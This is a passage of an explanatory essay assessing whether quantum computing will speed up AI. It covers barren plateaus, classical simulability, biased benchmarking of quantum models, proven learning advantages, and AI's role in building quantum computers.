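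Other researchers want to replace the neural network itself with a quantum circuit. In a variational circuit, some operations have adjustable angles, which function like a neural network's weights. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times, and a classical computer uses the measurements to adjust the angles. Such circuits can be short enough to run on today's quantum computers.

Quantum neural networks become very hard to train as they grow. McClean, Boixo and colleagues (2018) proved in *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* that in a wide class of randomly initialised circuits, the gradient (the slope that shows which way to adjust each of the circuit's angles) shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. They confirmed this in simulations of up to 24 qubits. A random circuit on n qubits spreads its state over 2^n amplitudes, and the effects of a small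 change in one angle nearly cancel out. The loss is then almost flat everywhere, like a plateau.

With n qubits, the typical slope is around 2^(−n/2), and distinguishing it from chance takes about 2^n runs. For 50 qubits, finding the slope for one angle would take about 10^15 runs, or 36 years at a million runs a second. Gradients can also vanish in ordinary networks with many layers, but a classical computer can calculate a tiny slope precisely with little extra computation, and better starting weights largely solved the problem. The 2026 review *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* still calls barren plateaus a major obstacle and explains that training without gradients doesn't avoid them.

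Some specially structured circuits provably avoid vanishing gradients, but *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) argues that the same structure usually makes the quantum computer unnecessary. Fully describing what a 50-qubit circuit can do to a measurement takes about 10^30 numbers, and the gradient vanishes because the useful signal is spread across all of them. The known remedies keep the signal within a much smaller set. If that set has, say, 125,000 numbers, an ordinary computer can simulate the calculation. It sometimes needs measurements from a quantum computer first, but it can then do the training alone.

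Cerezo and colleagues checked the common designs one by one but did not prove a general rule. They constructed one artificial exception and think good starting angles might help a large circuit that has barren plateaus elsewhere. Classical simulation could also be possible in principle but too slow in practice.

### Testing quantum models against ordinary ones

Published experiments make quantum models look better than they probably are. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) found 55 papers on quantum machine learning that mentioned outperforming something. About 40% reported that a quantum model had beaten a classical one, and only three reported the opposite. The study used a simulation to show how selective publication could produce this pattern. In it, 100 researchers each tried 20 quantum designs and published only the best. Quantum models scored 0.55 on average and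 classical ones 0.65, but the published quantum average was 0.74.

They then tested 12 influential quantum models, chosen partly at random, by simulating them with up to 18 qubits on 160 datasets from six kinds of task. Each task was to sort examples into two classes. They compared the quantum models with standard classical methods, such as small neural networks, with no special improvements.

The classical models did better overall. Most quantum models did about as well without entanglement, the correlations between qubits that make large quantum systems hard to simulate. Almost all the quantum models did especially badly on the easiest task, where a flat boundary separates the classes. The test provides little evidence about circuits too large to simulate, but it removes most of the experimental support for expecting them to do well on ordinary data.

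Newer demonstrations need the same kind of comparison. Parker (2026) reports in *Quantum Computing Rescues an AI at Its Memory Limit* that the company Multiverse Computing improved Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, by adding a module with about 6,000 parameters that ran on real quantum hardware. A classical module of the same size might do just as well, since hybrids of quantum and classical parts performed about as well as their purely classical versions in the tests by Bowles and colleagues.

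### Proven advantages in learning

Quantum computers have a proven advantage on some learning tasks. In 2021, Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme constructed a classification task whose labels depend on discrete logarithms, which a quantum computer can compute quickly with Shor's algorithm. A quantum computer can learn the task, while a classical one can do little better than guess unless there is a fast classical way to compute discrete logarithms. This shows that an exponential advantage in learning is possible, but real data isn't known to contain such a pattern.

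In 2022, Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues found that quantum computers have an exponential advantage in learning from quantum experiments. A quantum computer can store the states that an experiment produces and measure several together, while a conventional setup measures each one separately and loses information. Gundlach and colleagues consider this advantage real but doubt that it carries over to language or images. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026) reported signs of a learning advantage on hardware of roughly today's size.

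The strongest result for ordinary data concerns memory. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, studied machines that see examples one at a time and can't store them all. They proved that a small quantum computer can learn to classify such data, and that any classical machine needs exponentially more memory to do this in general. In simulations with film reviews and genetic data, fewer than 60 logical qubits were enough to match classical machines that stored 10,000 to a million times as many numbers.

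Their method avoids QRAM. The computer uses each example to rotate one of the amplitudes slightly, then discards the example. After enough examples, the rotations add up to the same operation the computer would perform if it had loaded the whole dataset.

For a dataset of N entries, the method needs about N × Q^2/ε examples, where Q is the number of times the algorithm consults the data and ε is the error. With a million entries, 100 consultations and 10% error, that is 10^11 examples, which would take at least 116 days at 10,000 steps a second. A phone could store the million entries. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that classical machines with enough memory may be faster. The method could be useful where an experiment produces more data than anyone can store.

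This method wouldn't relieve the shortage of memory for AI chips, because the quantum computer saves space by keeping only the information needed for one simple prediction rule. Holevo's bound, a theorem, limits n qubits to storing n retrievable bits, so 60 qubits can't hold the weights of a language model. A forecast to 2035 of the compute available for training or serving AI models can therefore leave out quantum computers.

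### Quantum computers as a source of data

Quantum computers could still help AI indirectly, by producing data that classical machines can't. Models that predict molecular properties learn partly from simulations, which are least reliable for molecules whose electrons interact strongly. A quantum computer could supply more accurate training examples for these molecules, and the model would then run on ordinary chips.

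Quantum computers would supply little data at first. *The Fast for the Curious* estimates eight hours per molecule. At that rate, one machine could do about 1,100 calculations a year, and a training set of a million would take about 900 years. The first results would be less useful for training a model from scratch than for checking and correcting simulations that need less computing power.

Early machines can already produce some data of this kind. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* reported in July 2026 that several groups had observed quantum phenomena that leading classical simulations could not reproduce. But the molecule calculation is too large for the machine IBM plans for 2029. If the hardware arrives on time, forecasters might reasonably expect better AI for chemistry and materials in the early 2030s, but this would have little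 effect on general-purpose models.

### AI in building quantum computers

So far, AI has helped quantum computing more than the reverse. One use is decoding, which means working out from repeated checks which errors have occurred. AlphaQubit, a neural network that Google announced in 2024, made about 6% fewer errors on data from one of Google's chips than the most accurate earlier decoder. It was too slow to keep up with such a chip during a calculation, and the improvement was small compared with the gain from using a larger error-correcting code.

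Language models have also helped reduce the number of operations needed to break RSA. *Large Language Models Can Help Mitigate Barren Plateaus in Quantum Neural Networks* (2025) proposes using language models to make quantum circuits easier to train. Better designs could make useful quantum computers available some years sooner. That matters for encryption and chemistry, but it would hardly change forecasts of AI, because loading data and reading out answers would still be problems.

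A new algorithm could allow quantum computers to train or run AI models, and AI might find one. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes how AI proved the conjecture, which had been open since 2008. Turturean chose the problem and built the research system at the company Physical Superintelligence. Copies of an unreleased Anthropic model proposed ideas, tested them and supervised one another. According to Swayne, the copies had a complete proof on the third day, and a computer checked it.

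Systems that can do this could search for quantum algorithms suited to neural networks. They could also search for classical algorithms that match existing quantum ones, as Tang did, and those would run immediately on millions of installed chips. A new quantum algorithm would be unusable until someone builds a large error-corrected machine, and probably QRAM as well if the algorithm has to read a model's weights. A quantum speedup of mainstream AI by 2035 therefore seems unlikely, though possible.
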